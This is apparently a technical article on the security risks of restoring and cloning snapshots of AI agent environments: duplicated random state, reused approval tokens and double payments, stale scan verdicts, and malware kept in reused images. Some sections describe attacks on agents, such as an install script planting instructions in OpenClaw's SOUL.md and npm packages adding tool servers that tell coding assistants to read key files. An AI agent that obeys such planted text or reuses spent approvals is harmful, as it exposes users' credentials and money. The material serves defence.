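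### How Linux learns that it is a clone

By February 2022, Amazon's work on Linux had apparently stalled. Donenfeld (2022), a Linux developer, proposed a simpler change that used an existing feature, the virtual machine generation identifier. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, gives Linux a random 128-bit number and replaces it after a restore. When notified of the change, Linux reseeds its random number generator and mixes in the new number, so two clones receive different entropy even if they are otherwise identical.

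The UAPI Group's specification for this identifier, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, requires a new number when a machine is cloned or restored to an earlier state, for example from a snapshot or backup. The number stays the same after a reboot, an ordinary pause or a live move to another host, because no second copy exists in those cases.

Linux has supported the identifier since version 5.18, and Firecracker has added it too. However, a restored machine can briefly run programs before Linux has handled the notice, which AWS engineers described as "slightly racy" in *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024). A library that reseeds from Linux during that time may receive repeated bytes and wrongly mark itself as safe.

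Reseeding Linux's random number generator leaves all other generators and UUIDs identical after a clone, as Chalios and Graf (2022) note in *#snapsafe*. A later version of Linux notifies programs when the identifier changes but doesn't share its value, because Linux uses it as entropy.

A newer device, VMClock, gives programs a counter that isn't secret, so they can read it safely. The hypervisor increases the counter before the restored machine starts running, so a library that checks it before each output doesn't have to wait for a notice. *ptp* (Itazuri, 2026), a series of Linux patches, added support for the counter and an optional notification to programs. The patches are now in the main Linux kernel source tree, and Firecracker has provided the device since version 1.15, released in March 2026. A library still has to check the counter or respond to the notification, and many existing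 programs were written before either existed.

Neither device covers every snapshot used for agents. When Podman and CRIU restore a container, its processes use the host's kernel, which was never cloned, so new bytes from `/dev/urandom` are fresh. But a random number generator inside a restored process continues from its saved state, and the generation identifier stays the same because the surrounding virtual machine has not changed. The same applies when DeltaBox copies a suspended process inside a running virtual machine.

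Some libraries detect copied processes by their process IDs. Mbed TLS, for example, reseeds its generator if the ID has changed. This works for most ordinary process copies, but a process in a cloned virtual machine keeps its ID. Mbed TLS therefore also provides one function that reseeds immediately after a restore and another that developers can call before the snapshot to force reseeding at the next use.

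### Values and secrets already in memory

Reseeding changes future output, but it doesn't change values a program has already generated. If a snapshot is taken after a program creates a nonce but before it uses the nonce to encrypt a message, both clones will use the same nonce, even if their generators have been reseeded. A service can avoid this by taking the snapshot while no request is in progress and making sure the program hasn't stored random values for later.

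A memory snapshot also preserves identifiers created at start-up. Linux generates a random `boot_id` at each boot, and all clones of a snapshot share the same one because they resume without rebooting. If a program uses such a value to identify its machine to a group of database servers, the servers may treat two clones as the same member.

A snapshot also writes any encryption keys in memory to storage. A program can have Linux keep a key out of swap files and crash reports, but this doesn't stop the hypervisor from copying the key with the rest of the machine's memory. Anyone who obtains the snapshot can search it for the key and the random number generator's state. Adding new entropy protects the generator's later output, but the key remains exposed.

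The memory-wiping feature that Amazon proposed would also let a program exclude a key from the snapshot and fetch it again from a key service after the restore. Without such a feature, the program can erase the key before the snapshot or load it only after the clone starts. If clones must have separate identities, each needs a different key.

A clone similarly needs to close each saved connection and open a new one, which gives it a new encrypted session but takes time. Restore software can also process events in the wrong order. Firecracker version 1.16 fixed a fault in which, after a restore, new data could arrive before the virtual machine had acknowledged a reset of its communication channel with the host. This broke established connections.

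### Starting an AWS Lambda MicroVM

AWS starts every Lambda MicroVM from a memory snapshot of the finished build. According to its 2026 documentation, the developer is responsible for part of the reset.

Suppose a developer deploys a service that accepts jobs from agents. During the build, the service chooses an instance ID, creates a key for signing replies, seeds a random generator for job numbers and connects to a database. If two MicroVMs cloned from that build then start accepting jobs, both use the same instance ID and signing key, and their job numbers can collide.

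AWS tells developers to generate unique values after a MicroVM starts and provides a lifecycle hook, `/run`, for resetting values created earlier. In this example, code in the hook should choose a new instance ID, replace the signing key, reseed the job-number generator and check the database connection. The service shouldn't accept a job until these steps are finished. AWS's software libraries usually reconnect automatically, but the developer's code may not.

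For random numbers, AWS recommends cryptographic libraries that get their entropy from `/dev/random` or `/dev/urandom`, and lists standard ones for Java, Node.js, Python and .NET. Python's `secrets` module gets random bytes from the operating system, but its ordinary `random` module keeps its generator's state in the process's memory, which clones will share.

OpenSSL, a common encryption library, has its own random number generator, so AWS supplies a patched version in its base image and as a separate package. A setup agent that chooses another base image to solve an installation problem could lose the patch, and the project's tests would probably still pass. Some packages also include their own copy of OpenSSL, and replacing the system's copy won't change it.

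### Comparing two clones

A developer can look for duplicate values by starting two clones from one snapshot and immediately requesting the same kinds of values from both. The test should use processes that were already running when the snapshot was taken, since a new Python process would seed itself again and hide the problem. Each generator should also produce at least one value before the snapshot, because some generators don't choose a seed until their first use.

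| Value from each clone | What a match reveals |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes from `/dev/urandom` | Linux had not taken in new entropy before the read |
| A series of UUIDs from the running application | The application's generator was copied and not reseeded |
| The instance ID and `boot_id` | The clones inherited an identity |
| Hashes of session and signing keys | The clones share a secret |
| The next nonce for each inherited key | Encrypted messages may reveal their contents |

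The developer should compare every UUID with the whole list from the other clone, since the same UUID may appear at different positions in the two lists. The developer should also disconnect outside services or replace them with test versions so that the clones don't submit real orders or jobs. After the first comparison, the developer can run the reset hook and repeat the test to see whether the hook works. Even if it does, values generated before it ran may already have been used.

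Matching long random values are clear evidence of shared state, but different values don't rule it out, because unrelated details can hide the fault. Everspaugh and colleagues restored each of 27 snapshots twice and generated an encryption key with OpenSSL each time. In many cases, both restores received identical bytes from `/dev/urandom`, but OpenSSL also mixed in leftover memory, which usually differed. When they turned off Linux's random arrangement of memory addresses, 23 of 30 snapshots produced the same private key twice.

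One of the original 27 produced two different RSA keys that shared a secret prime number, which a test that checked only whether the keys differed would have missed. In RSA encryption, each public key contains the product of two secret primes. Anyone who has both public keys can find the shared prime by calculating the greatest common divisor of the two products, and can then work out both private keys.

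Timing also affects whether clones repeat random output. In one test, output repeated on Xen but not on VMware, because the result depended on whether a read happened before new entropy arrived. A test that uses only one pair of clones, or starts a few seconds late, can therefore miss an intermittent fault. Everspaugh and colleagues restored each snapshot ten times and started reading as soon as a program inside the virtual machine detected the restore.

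Even when two clones produce different values, someone who has the snapshot may be able to predict them. The researchers estimated that on Xen, such an attacker might need only about a million guesses to find the generator's second output after a restore, and about 134 million to find its tenth. These are minimum estimates for an old version of Linux, but output that weak could still pass a test that only checks whether two clones' values differ. The developer also needs to confirm that the hypervisor provides the generation identifier, that Linux acts on it, and that each library in the image reseeds before its first use.

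## Old approvals and stale checks after a restore

Restoring a snapshot resets an agent's state but not the banks, mailboxes and permission servers it deals with. Suppose a manager approves an invoice at 10:00 and the system saves the agent's state. The agent pays the invoice at 10:05 and crashes a minute later, before recording the payment. The restored agent has the approval but no record of the payment, so it pays again.

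The bank's records are outside the recovery boundary, the part of a system's state that a restore brings back. A restore can therefore work as designed and still produce a combination of old and new state that never existed. An approval or test result that was sound at 10:00 may be wrong for that combination.

### Three recovery boundaries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and found three kinds of boundary.

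LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, restore only framework state (the conversation, intermediate results and remaining steps) and leave the project's files alone. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a similar feature that restores the data of one session. If a tool has changed an outside system, the developer has to restore that system separately. Google also advises against rewinding an active session, because the rewind doesn't happen in a single indivisible step.

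Coding agents more often restore workspace files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, which runs inside a code editor, keep old versions of the project's files in a separate Git repository. These copies don't include running processes or files elsewhere on the machine, and Hermes also skips files larger than 10 MB. Claude Code tracks only the edits made with its own file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that a rewind won't undo file changes the agent makes with shell commands.

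The third kind covers the whole machine, as E2B's memory snapshots do. E2B recommends taking one before a risky step such as a database migration, and starting a new sandbox from it if the step fails. That works if the database runs inside the sandbox, but a remote database would stay migrated while the code went back. If the agent's conversation is stored outside the sandbox, it isn't restored either.

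### Two payments and a reused approval

To prevent accidental repeats, banks have the caller attach a unique ID to each request and ignore a second request with the same ID. A restored agent gets past this check because it writes the request again with a new ID, so the bank treats the repeat as a new payment. Clones cause the opposite problem when they generate identical IDs, which can make a service drop a genuine order.

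Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code running on the language model Qwen3-32B. They saved the agent's state just before it made a transfer through a simulated bank, which checked for repeated IDs. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. Turning off the model's random sampling wouldn't reliably prevent the double payments, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change what the model writes.

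Their second experiment used a single-use approval token. In the scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent uses the token to delete it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The simulated server accepted the used token in both attempts when it checked only the token's signature, but it rejected every reuse when it kept a list of used tokens.

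This result depends on the server, so two attempts are stronger evidence here than they would be about a model's behaviour. A token's signature is still valid the second time, so a server that checks nothing else will accept it again. Another weakness in the scenario is that the token did not name the first customer. If it had, it could not have authorised deleting the second customer's data.

The experiment simulated all the services and used one model for the agent, so it doesn't show how often real banks would pay twice. But Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and most of the reports were about actions that ran twice. They also cite a bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an operator restored Vault's database from a snapshot. In that case the server had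 recorded the token's use, but the restore rolled that record back.

Several copies of an agent can also use one approval at the same time. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) paused a LangGraph workflow at a step that needed a person's approval, then had several processes resume it at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action; in the other four, the rate was at least 93%. Resuming the workflow again after it had finished did nothing. In another test, Khan answered the same saved request twice, first with yes and then with no. LangGraph returned the result of the yes both times and gave no warning.

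These tests used fixed programs instead of a language model, so the duplicates didn't come from a model rewording its request. Khan works alone and has not yet published the test code. His fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. In 10 repetitions on each of two databases, one process went ahead and the rest got an error. The fix works with clones only if the database is outside the snapshot. If it is a file on the saved disk, every clone gets its own copy and can claim the approval there.

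### When old state meets the present

Wu and colleagues describe a restored agent system as a mixture of three things. Components inside the recovery boundary return to their state at the snapshot time, *t*₁. The agent's other components may have kept running, which makes them newer, or restarted, which may make them older. The outside world remains in its state at the restore time, *t*₂.

They express the fit between saved state *s* and the outside world *W* as a function Γ(*s*, *W*), which equals 1 if the judgments and assumptions in *s* are valid in *W* and 0 if they are not. When the system takes the snapshot at *t*₁, Γ(*s*, *W*(*t*₁)) = 1. The restore at *t*₂ goes wrong if Γ(*s*, *W*(*t*₂)) = 0. Since *s* is the same both times, examining the snapshot can't reveal the problem. Its digest will still match, so the agent has to check the outside world to learn that something has changed.

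This mismatch with the outside world is one of five failures that Wu and colleagues define. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The framework saves the fact that a deployment file passed validation, but not the file. After a crash, the file comes back from its original template, and the agent deploys it unchecked. |
| Inconsistent parts | The agent fixes a vulnerable file and tests it. A restore brings back the conversation from after the test and the file from before the fix. |
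| Outside mismatch | The agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and the restored agent sends that person the next document. |
| Divergent replay | A randomly chosen set of tests finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the restore, it draws a different set, which passes, and releases the software. |
| Unrecorded effect | The agent creates a cloud credential and crashes before noting its identifier. It then creates a second one, while the first stays active and nobody keeps track of it. |

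A larger snapshot can prevent the first two failures, because they concern the agent's own components, but it can't prevent an outside mismatch or an unrecorded effect. Divergent replay can happen even if nothing outside has changed, because a language model may produce different output from the same starting point. Divergent replay also lets someone who can trigger restores repeat a random check until it passes.

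### A clean scan for infected files

In their main demonstration, Wu and colleagues asked Hermes to remove malicious code from a software project, scan the result and prepare it for release. Hermes saves the project's files just before it edits them, so the saved copy contained the malicious code. Hermes then removed the code, and the scanner correctly passed the cleaned files.

A later release step failed, and the user restored the saved files. This brought back the malicious code, but the agent still had the scan result for the cleaned files and treated the check as done. It released the infected project without scanning it again. The result was correct for the cleaned files, and nobody had forged it or tampered with the snapshot.

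In this demonstration, the agent followed an attacker's instructions, which led to the failed step and recommended the rollback. A user could produce the same combination by accident, because both Cline and Claude Code offer to restore the files while keeping the conversation. This is useful when the agent has learned something worth keeping, but every test result in that conversation then refers to files that are no longer there.

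In the demonstration with Cline, the agent had to create a forwarding rule for a disposable test mailbox. The mail service stored which mailbox was active, and the agent later switched it to a real one for a read-only check. The user then restored only the task history, which returned the agent to the point where it still had to create the rule. The service was still set to the real mailbox, so it applied the rule there and forwarded real mail. Naming the mailbox in the request would have prevented this.

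For LangGraph, the researchers put a payment and its receipt check in one node, or workflow step. The payment succeeded but the receipt check failed, so LangGraph did not save the node as complete. On recovery, it ran the whole node again and paid twice. *Durable execution*, a page in LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, explains that a resumed workflow starts from the beginning of the node where it stopped. It advises wrapping each action that affects the outside world in a separate task, so that LangGraph can look up the saved result instead of repeating the action.

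Khan found that this protection failed after a crash. In LangGraph 1.2.9, a completed task ran again even though its result was in the database. CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated completed work after a restore, contrary to its documentation. In that test, the workflow's counter still finished at the correct value, 11, because CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the beginning. Only a separate log showed that the action had happened twice.

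### What happened in 1,735 restored runs

Wu and colleagues measured how often the five failures occur by running 347 tasks on each of five systems. They used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and operating-system, database and simulated household tasks from AgentBench. Agents running on the model DeepSeek-v4 carried out the tasks, used the logs to work out which later steps depended on which earlier state, and listed possible failures. Another agent restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and tested whether those failures occurred.

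The table gives the share of runs with each failure, calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Boundary | Missing internal state | Inconsistent parts | Outside mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph | Framework | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | Framework | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | Workspace | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
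| Cline | Workspace | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | Whole machine | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All runs | | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B saves files and memory at the same moment, so it had neither of the internal failures. It still had outside mismatches in 55 runs and divergent replay in half of them. Hermes and Cline restore more than LangGraph and CrewAI do, but they were the only ones with inconsistent parts, because they can restore files and conversations to different times.

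Wu and colleagues point out that the figures can't be used to rank the systems by security, because each system saved its state at different moments. The researchers chose to snapshot E2B after every tool call, for example, while CrewAI's checkpoints came before the agent had learned anything about the outside world. Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks changed anything outside the test environment. An agent that sends emails or pays invoices would have many more chances to leave an effect unrecorded.

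The high rates also depend on a broad definition. The analysing agent marked state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. The researchers reran the steps after the checkpoint three times, and divergent replay meant that the agent took a different relevant path. The 67.7% therefore measures how readily agents change course, and many of those changes may be harmless. However, the researchers used malicious instructions to turn a sample of 30 confirmed failures of various kinds into attacks, and all 30 worked.

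People then checked every case and mostly agreed with the model's labels, which had 98.7% precision and 99.9% recall. Those figures imply that about 40 of the 1,166 reports of missing state were false alarms and that the system missed about four unrecorded effects. The check shows that the model applied the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions identify the failures that matter in practice. The researchers also triggered every restore themselves, so the rates measure how often a restore caused a failure in these tasks, not how often agents in ordinary use need a restore.

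### Saving before or after the action

One possible remedy is to change when the system records its progress. If it records a payment after making it, a crash between the two steps leads to a second payment. Recording the payment first prevents this, but if the system then crashes before paying, the payment is never made, because the restored agent finds it marked as done.

Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between taking the action and recording it. Acting before recording failed in 90 workflows and recording before acting failed in 93, which shows that changing the order only changes which mistake the agent makes. The researchers placed the interruptions where they would do harm, so these counts don't predict how often a real crash would fall between the two steps.

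Workflow services leave this choice to the developer. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* rerun any step that was in progress, so its effects must be safe to repeat. AWS does the same by default but also offers an "at-most-once" setting, which it recommends for charging a card or sending a text message. Under that setting, a customer might never be charged if the system crashes during the step. For many businesses, a missed charge is better than a double charge because they can still send the bill again. To avoid both mistakes, the agent has to check with the payment service whether the payment went through.

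### Binding a verdict to what it checked

The infected release depended on a scan result that showed a pass but didn't identify the files that had passed. A result that may be used after a restore should include the digest of what was checked, the time of the check and the outside conditions it relied on. For example, it might show that files with a certain digest passed scanner version 3.2 at 09:40 on 14 August, using that morning's list of known malware.

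Checking the digest would have stopped the infected release, because the infected files have a different digest from the cleaned ones. The release program should calculate the digest itself from the files it is about to publish. If it accepts the digest from the agent's conversation, the agent can supply the old digest along with the old verdict. The digest also has to cover everything in the release, or someone could restore an unchecked file alongside the checked ones.

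The date of a check matters even when the files haven't changed, because a scanner may detect malware today that it would have missed last month. The record of a check should also include the outside conditions it relied on, such as the version of a remote service that a test called or the membership list used in a decision to send documents. A signed record of an image's origin doesn't replace these details, because it covers how somebody built the image and not whether a later check still applies.

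Agents often save such facts in words whose meaning changes after a restore. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in their runs that depended on outside context, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If an agent notes that a certificate is valid now and is restored a month later, the note will seem to refer to the day of the restore. Dates, version numbers and account names keep their meaning. A random check can also be made repeatable by saving the selected tests outside the snapshot before running them, so that a restored agent has to use the same ones.

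*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's conversation and its environment to the same point, so old verdicts stay with the files they describe. It takes earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again. It also gives the restored agent a summary of what was learned in the abandoned attempt, so that the agent doesn't repeat a failed idea. If that summary says the tests passed, it should include the digest of the tested files, as any other verdict should.

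### Recording use outside the snapshot

A record of whether an approval has been used must be kept outside the agent's recovery boundary. Recording which tokens have been used is not enough. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server may refuse the old token and then issue a new one for the same approval.

One study tested how agents behave when they can't tell whether an action succeeded. Across 10,152 runs with three families of models, the agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A server that tracked only token IDs issued a new token for every repeated request.

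The CapLease system ties each approval to one exact action, one confirmation by a person and a fixed number of uses. The server marks a use as prepared before the agent acts, and as committed when the outside service returns a receipt. If the system crashes in between, it continues the prepared use instead of starting a new one. An ordinary database on the server, with the same records and rules but no special token, gave the same protection.

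Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the processes in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate actions when the receiving service could recognise a repeated request, but duplicates appeared when it could not. The guarantee also assumes that the record itself is not rolled back, as it was in the Vault case, and that the server recognises when two differently written requests mean the same thing. With rules written for each tool, the server missed 0.9% of equivalent requests in a separate test, down from 13.9%.

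An idempotency key is the ID that marks a request as a repeat, and it works only if the caller sends the same key with every retry. The agent in the ACRFence experiment generated a new key. A program can avoid this by calculating the key from the invoice number and the approval, so that the restored agent, or any clone, uses the same key for the same payment. Stripe, a payment company, returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details, such as another amount.

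But Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a later request with the same key as new. An agent restored from last week's snapshot could therefore pay again even if it reuses the original key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises callers to retry within the first 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original payment. If the snapshot is older than that, the agent should look up the invoice before it sends anything.

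Zheng and colleagues propose a defence for services without such protection. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the old response if the two meant the same thing, and block a changed request until somebody explicitly started a new branch of the work. They have not built this system, and they note that the model could misjudge a request or be fooled by an attacker.

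A restored environment should also check whether its saved information is still valid before the agent does any work. A start-up program can query the permission server to confirm that an approval is still valid and unused, compare the files with the digests in saved verdicts, and fetch the current list of recipients. If it can't reach the permission server, it should keep the agent from acting on the approval. The agent needs to repeat the relevant check just before an irreversible action, because a manager could withdraw the approval after start-up. Almost none of the research classified in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) addresses expiring a token when the authority behind it lapses.

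If many clones will use a snapshot, it is simpler to take it before anyone has approved anything. An approval in a snapshot reaches every clone, just as a saved cookie does, and each clone has equal reason to use it. A manager could not practically approve a thousand clones one by one, but a single approval can allow a fixed number of uses. In tests by Xu and colleagues with limits of up to ten uses, CapLease never exceeded the limit.

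## Malicious code preserved in a reused image

When a package registry withdraws a malicious release, new downloads of it stop, but installed copies remain, and a copy inside a snapshot goes to every clone. A backdoor in a base image likewise reaches every image built on it. An attacker intends this code to run, unlike a stub written by a setup agent or a key that somebody forgot to delete.

### Three hours of exposure and 6,000 runs

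Suppose attackers publish a malicious release of a popular package at noon, and the registry withdraws it at three o'clock. At one o'clock, a developer's build installs the package's newest release and saves a snapshot. Agents then start 200 runs a day from it for 30 days. All 6,000 runs inherit the malicious package, and nearly all of them start after the registry has withdrawn it.

If each run had installed the package afresh, only the 25 or so runs started in those three hours would have received it. A snapshot taken the day before would have exposed none. If the developer takes one snapshot every 30 days at a random time, the chance that it falls within a given three-hour window is 3 in 720, or 1 in 240. Since 6,000 runs divided by 240 is 25, both methods expose the same number of runs on average. With the snapshot, a compromise is much less likely but affects a whole month of runs.

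That average applies only if nobody intervenes. If the developer retires the snapshot after two days, 400 runs inherit the package instead of 6,000. The clones are unaffected by whether the registry has withdrawn the package, because they already have it and don't download it again. Exposure ends once nobody can start the snapshot and the last clone has stopped, unless somebody has saved a clone as a new snapshot.

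### The xz-utils backdoor on Docker Hub

Most Linux distributions include xz-utils, a set of compression tools. A developer known as Jia Tan contributed to the project for two years, gained the trust of its maintainers and then added a backdoor. Andres Freund, who works on the database Postgres, discovered it in March 2024. According to Docker's *OpenSSH and XZ/liblzma*, he was measuring performance and noticed that the SSH server was using too much processor time. By then, Debian, Fedora and openSUSE had distributed the backdoored packages.

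The backdoor was in `liblzma`, a library that the SSH server loads on some systems. A library can hold several versions of one function for different processors, and a small routine called a resolver picks one when a program loads the library. Jia Tan altered two resolvers to start a chain of changes inside the SSH server that ended by replacing three functions that handle encryption keys. An attacker with the right private key could then use the backdoor by connecting to the server.

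More than a year later, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported 12 Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. Ten had tags dated 11 March 2024, over two weeks before the discovery. Binarly had collected nearly 15 TB of images to improve its search for secrets, and scanned them with a tool that looks for altered resolvers in compiled files. The tool detects the technique itself, so it doesn't depend on a package's stated version.

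Finding the descendants of those 12 images was harder, because Docker Hub has no index of the images built on a given base and its nearly 12 million repositories are too many to scan. Binarly listed by hand some repositories that probably used Debian, added others that it found by searching the web for the base images' hashes, and wrote a script to check every image in them. The resulting list of descendants has 24 entries from 10 repositories, including images for running automated builds. Binarly puts the total at more than 35 images.

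Four of the 24 entries were the newest version available, so a user who kept those images up to date would still have had the backdoor. The true number of affected images is probably higher, because Binarly checked only Debian's images and those built directly on them, not further images built on those. Because the list was made by hand, the count also can't be turned into a rate for Docker Hub as a whole.

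### Why Debian left the images up

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but they declined. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* quotes the reply from Tianon Gravi, who called the possible routes of attack "wafer thin". Gravi added that the images were very old and came from Debian's development versions, which nobody should have used in production even when they were new. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that the maintainers regard the images as "historical artifacts".

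The maintainers' assessment of the risk rests on three conditions for using the backdoor, listed by the security company Anvilogic. The container must have an SSH server installed and running, and the attacker must be able to reach it over the network and have the private key. Most containers run a single program and no SSH server. Even where a setup agent has installed one, an intruder without the key couldn't use the backdoor.

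Binarly accepts that these conditions limit the practical danger, but considers leaving such images publicly available a significant risk. The maintainers' estimate seems right for their own 12 images. Their advice to avoid old development builds is less useful to someone who downloads the newest version of another project's image without knowing which Debian image it was built on. The estimate also depends on this particular backdoor doing nothing until its owner connects. Code that steals credentials and sends them out by itself doesn't need an SSH server or a connection from the attacker.

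### LiteLLM and the scanner that exposed it

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many different language models, and agent frameworks often install it as a dependency. The malicious releases collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to a server outside the project's control. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

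LiteLLM release 1.82.8 placed a file named `litellm_init.pth` among the installed packages. Python processes files of this type every time it starts, so the code in them can run in a clone even if the agent never uses LiteLLM. Such malware can steal credentials present during the build, and once it runs in a clone, it can also steal keys the clone receives at start-up, even though the snapshot never contained them.

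Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the upload at 10:39 and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes and found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. The download count is a poor guide to the number of affected environments, because one download can end up in a snapshot with thousands of clones, and one developer's repeated builds can account for many downloads.

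LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build recipe pinned the dependencies. The project warns that other people's images are affected if their builds installed LiteLLM without a fixed version during the attack, and it tells users to check their Docker builds.

Images of Trivy itself did contain malware. The scanner's advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), reports that attackers published a malicious version, 0.69.4, on 19 March, which was available for about three hours. Three days later, they uploaded images tagged 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 to Docker Hub, where they stayed for about ten hours. The project has removed them all but warns that copies may remain in caches. In *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), Docker tells customers to search their machines, registry mirrors and caches for three digests. Burckhardt (2026), of the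 security company Socket, adds that other publishers' images may have picked up the malicious program if they were rebuilt while it was available. None of these sources reports how many copies survived.

Users who referred to Trivy's images by digest kept getting the older, clean ones when the attackers moved the tags. A digest recorded after downloading a bad image doesn't give this protection. Docker kept the contents of the malicious images in quarantine, where its investigators could study them but customers couldn't download them. Debian could preserve its historical images similarly.

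### Altered instructions and tool settings

An attacker can also leave plain text that changes how an agent behaves. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, reads standing instructions from a file named `SOUL.md` at the start of each session. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026), a report from the security company Lasso, describes an attack that changed this file inside NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed setup for OpenClaw. The user asked the agent to build a project with a particular package. When the agent installed it, the package's installation script added an instruction to `SOUL.md` and created a recurring job. Pearl found that an attacker could also change the agent's memories, skills and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events).

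The attack broke none of the sandbox's rules, because the agent was allowed to install packages and the file was inside the sandbox. NVIDIA replied that the attack was outside the scope of its disclosure programme, because NemoClaw uses a sandbox to limit the effects of such attacks. Pearl disagrees, because the changed instruction affects every later session and the script could send data out. The test used an early alpha version, and Pearl had to change four settings by hand, three of which no longer need changing in later versions. The test shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

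Pearl did not test saving the sandbox, but `SOUL.md` is an ordinary file, so a snapshot taken after the change would copy the altered instructions to every clone. In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl says that restoring a snapshot can undo local changes but can't bring back leaked data. Restoring undoes the changes only if the snapshot predates the attack. A memory snapshot may also preserve an agent that has already read the altered file, and correcting the file would not remove the altered instructions from that agent's conversation.

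Clearing the conversation isn't always enough either. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported an attack that planted instructions in the definition of a locally run model, which stays in place when an operator resets the conversation. Other malware changes an agent's tools. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes 19 packages that could add a malicious tool server to the settings of coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. The tools looked harmless, but their descriptions contained instructions to read files where developers keep keys.

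A scanner that looks for known malicious code may miss an English sentence telling an agent to prefer a certain package, especially in a file meant to contain instructions. Making the file read-only would prevent the change, but many users want their agents to update their own instructions. For a shared snapshot, the developer can keep a reviewed copy of the file outside the environment and load it into each clone at start-up. Agents can then update their instructions during their own runs without passing the changes on. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) similarly recommends controlling an agent's write access to storage that outlasts the environment.

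### Why cleaning in place is weak evidence

If a developer starts a clone of a snapshot, uninstalls a malicious package and saves the result, a search for the package would find nothing, but its installation script may have changed other parts of the system. In February 2026, an attacker published a release of the coding agent Cline's command-line tool that also installed a separate program, OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports advice to update Cline and check separately for OpenClaw, because updating Cline doesn't remove it.

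A reused image can also contain malicious code, which can be more dangerous than an unwanted agent. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The tampered copy affected only Windows and macOS, so Linux containers were not at risk. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension added an SSH key to the computer and installed a way to keep running. Replacing the extension's files with a clean version would not by itself remove a key stored elsewhere. Pearl's recurring job likewise used its own copy of the script, so it could continue after somebody deleted the package.

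A cleaned environment can behave normally when tested and still contain malware. The malware in the 19 npm packages waits 48 to 96 hours before starting its second stage, so an afternoon of tests could miss it. Malware with administrator rights can also alter the programs a developer uses to inspect the system. In either case, the developer has evidence only that the known malicious files are gone.

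Sometimes the snapshot holds the only copy of something valuable, such as a package its author has withdrawn. The developer can then copy out only that package and compare it with a trusted checksum or its source code, which leaves far less to examine than keeping the whole environment.

### Recalling a compromised snapshot

The first step is to find the affected snapshots. The Trivy advisory lists digests for the malicious images and the individual program files. A team that keeps software inventories can search them for these digests and for the affected versions. It should also check builds made during the attack, using the longest plausible period when accounts of its timing disagree. LiteLLM's guidance covers installations between 10:39 and 16:00, although its maintainers think the releases were available for only 40 minutes.

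A search for the original image's digest will miss its descendants, because each has its own digest. Descendants usually share the original's layers, so the team can search for the layers' digests instead. Among Binarly's 12 Debian images, four pairs had different image digests but the same hash for their stored contents. Searching by layer fails if a build merged the layers or copied out only one program, so the team also needs to search for the malicious file itself. Snapshots of running clones are easier to trace if the system records each snapshot's parent when saving it.

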